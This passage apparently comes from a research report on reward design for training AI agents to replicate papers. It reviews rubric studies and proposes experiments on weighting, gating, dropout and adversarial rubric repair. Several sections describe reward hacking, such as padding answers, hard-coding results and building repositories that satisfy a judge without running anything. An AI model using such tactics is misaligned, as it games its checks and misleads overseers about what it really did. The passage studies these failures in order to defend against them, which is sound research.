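| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

On writing tasks, training with the weighted sum improved the answers, and the study doesn't explain why. The incentive to add material was about as strong as in dialogue, so the edit test doesn't fully predict the effects of training.

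Science is probably the closest of the four to replication. Its criteria require specific steps, such as deriving a particular energy threshold, and an answer can't meet them just by mentioning a term. The model lost appropriateness mainly by adding correct but unrequested material. It's debatable whether that makes an answer worse, and the two judges without a rubric disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90% of the pairs it decided.

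Unrequested material may be less harmful in a code repository than in advice to a worried parent. The greater risk in replication is code that looks right but doesn't work, which none of these experiments measured. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them also recovered very little, so simply regrouping PaperBench's leaves might not be enough.

### Making credit depend on other criteria

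Instead of grouping criteria, a rubric can specify which ones depend on others. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared three rewards that differ only in how they combine the judge's scores. One is the weighted sum. Hard gating removes all credit for a criterion if its prerequisite fails. Their own method, GEAR, removes only part of it:

adjusted score = judge's score × product of [q + (1 − q)λ] over its prerequisites

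Here q is the estimated chance that a prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks of medical, writing and legal answers, over three training runs:

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
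| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistake by the judge on a criterion can cancel the credit for everything that depends on it. All-or-nothing groups helped in ProRubric, but the studies measured different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Lv and colleagues used HealthBench as one of their benchmarks, and in the ProRubric experiment a model's HealthBench coverage rose while its appropriateness fell. Higher scores on such benchmarks therefore don't rule out the same problem in Lv and colleagues' experiment.

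Lv and colleagues say that PaperBench's tree organises grading, but that nobody has studied it as a way to combine rewards in training. Their formula could make a working run a prerequisite for code credit. With code, execution and results weighted 3:1:1, Submission A from the earlier example, which has all its code written but nothing run, would fall from 0.60 to 0.36 if the link between execution and code credit were weak, and to 0.12 if it were strong. Submission B, which fully replicated half of the paper, would keep its 0.50. This penalty is much less harsh than giving code no credit until it runs, and it would still rank B first.

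A complete veto may be a better way to handle cheating. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any criterion designed to catch reward hacking. Faraday's rubric has no such veto. Adding one would penalize cheating much more heavily, but it would also severely punish an honest agent whenever the judge mistakenly flagged it for cheating.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, because a model can exploit a weak criterion more easily if it counts at every step. All attempts in a GRPO group were graded with the same reduced rubric so that their rewards stayed comparable. The tests always used the full rubric.

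They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers on separate benchmarks. The late scores below are averages for steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Science: best score | Science: late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
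| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half of the criteria raised the score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But the best score in medicine was nearly the same with or without dropout, and in science the late score with dropout was still about ten points below the best score without it. Stopping training at the right point would have helped more, but finding that point requires an outside judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token.

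Dropout at 60% did slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's attempts also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 compared with 28.2 in medicine). Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates the reward on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

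Random dropout works less well when several criteria have nearly the same requirement. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria as a block improved the late scores further in both fields and at all three model sizes. Replication rubrics would probably need block dropout. In PaperBench's rubric for physics-informed neural networks, for example, if half of the execution leaves were removed at random, hundreds that reward almost the same behaviour would remain.

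### Attacking the rubric before training

Researchers can also find a rubric's weaknesses before a model has learned to exploit them. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), one language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have been preserved. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

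In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacking answer does this but places Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Grading with the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

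Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. Some leads were small. On one test that adjusts for answer length, Qwen3-4B had a win rate of 42.4% when trained with these rubrics and 42.2% with the runner-up.

For replication, the attacker would have to build a repository that satisfies the judge without running the experiment, perhaps with hard-coded results or a ready-made skill library like the one in Claude's Voyager attempt. The attacker probably couldn't satisfy all of the several hundred leaves, so each attack would need to target a single experiment. Each accepted repair would also make the rubric more specific to known tricks, and an agent in training might still find others.

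### Credit for empty assurances

*MetaRubric*, which adjusts its weights during training, also reports that a judge may give credit for information or an action that is completely absent. The study calls this error "Vacuous Credit", and no choice of weights would remove it. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit.

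To measure how often this happens, researchers had GPT-5.5 write two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. One version removed the content that the criterion required but kept the general statements around it, and the other did the reverse.

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
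| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content reduced the credit more, but most of it remained. The equivalent test in replication would be to delete an experiment's training loop and keep the comments, configuration files and README that describe it. The judges used here are weak by current standards, and a judge might notice a missing function in code more reliably than a missing question to a patient.

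*MetaRubric* addresses the problem by asking the judge for three scores on each criterion, from 0 to 1, and using the lowest:

criterion score = min(satisfied, required content present, claim supported)

A replication judge could apply this rule to a rubric leaf that grades a result. A correct number reported without a run to support it would score 1 for matching the paper and 0 for support, so the leaf would get no credit.

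The full method also includes revised criteria and a separate model that answers factual questions from the response. It beat ordinary GRPO in every comparison, by 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Its lead over other training algorithms was sometimes tiny, such as 76.8% versus 76.6% when training Qwen3-8B. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two other benchmarks. Each configuration ran only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

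### What a matching experiment on replication would look like

The cheapest first step would be to repeat the edit test on finished submissions. Researchers could take 20 submissions and make four altered copies of each, for example by deleting a training run, adding a useless script, replacing the paper's method with a generic one, or hard-coding a result. Grading all 100 originals and copies at PaperBench's original price of $66 per submission would cost $6,600, plus the computing time to run them. Researchers could then apply each scoring rule to the same leaf marks to see how it changes the reward for each edit.

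The main experiment would train copies of one model on the same papers, with the same judge and the same time limits, and change only the reward:

| Reward | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, code three times results | Whether code-heavy credit shifts effort away from results |
| Weighted sum, results three times code | Whether changing the weights is enough |
| Code keeps a fifth of its credit unless it runs | Whether a soft prerequisite helps |
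| Code, execution and results must all pass for each experiment | Whether removing compensation helps |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | Whether separate marks are the problem |

The tasks and judge from *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* would be suitable, but the rubrics would need separate leaves for code, execution and results. A sixth version could use weights based on difficulty, like the 1:2:3 scale that Liu, Pei and colleagues used.

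The tasks would have to be easy enough for the untrained model to succeed occasionally. If it has a 5% chance of completing an experiment and each task contains just one, about 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and the all-or-nothing reward will provide no training signal in those groups. With ten independent experiments per task, under 2% of groups will contain no success. Papers with several small experiments would therefore suit this comparison better than Replica's single figures.

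Researchers should compare the agents on a measure that was not used in training. People or a fixed program could rerun the agents' submissions for new papers, trace each number to the run that produced it, and count the results that match. The researchers should also record how much time each agent spends writing code and running experiments, because the weights are supposed to change that balance. With three training runs per rule, the five versions would need 15 runs.

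If the code-heavy sum raised the rubric score while the number of confirmed results fell below the untrained model's, replication would show the same pattern as medicine. If both sums produced equally few confirmed results and the grouped reward produced more, the problem would be adding the criterion scores together. If the results-heavy sum did as well as the grouped reward, that would suggest better weights are enough.
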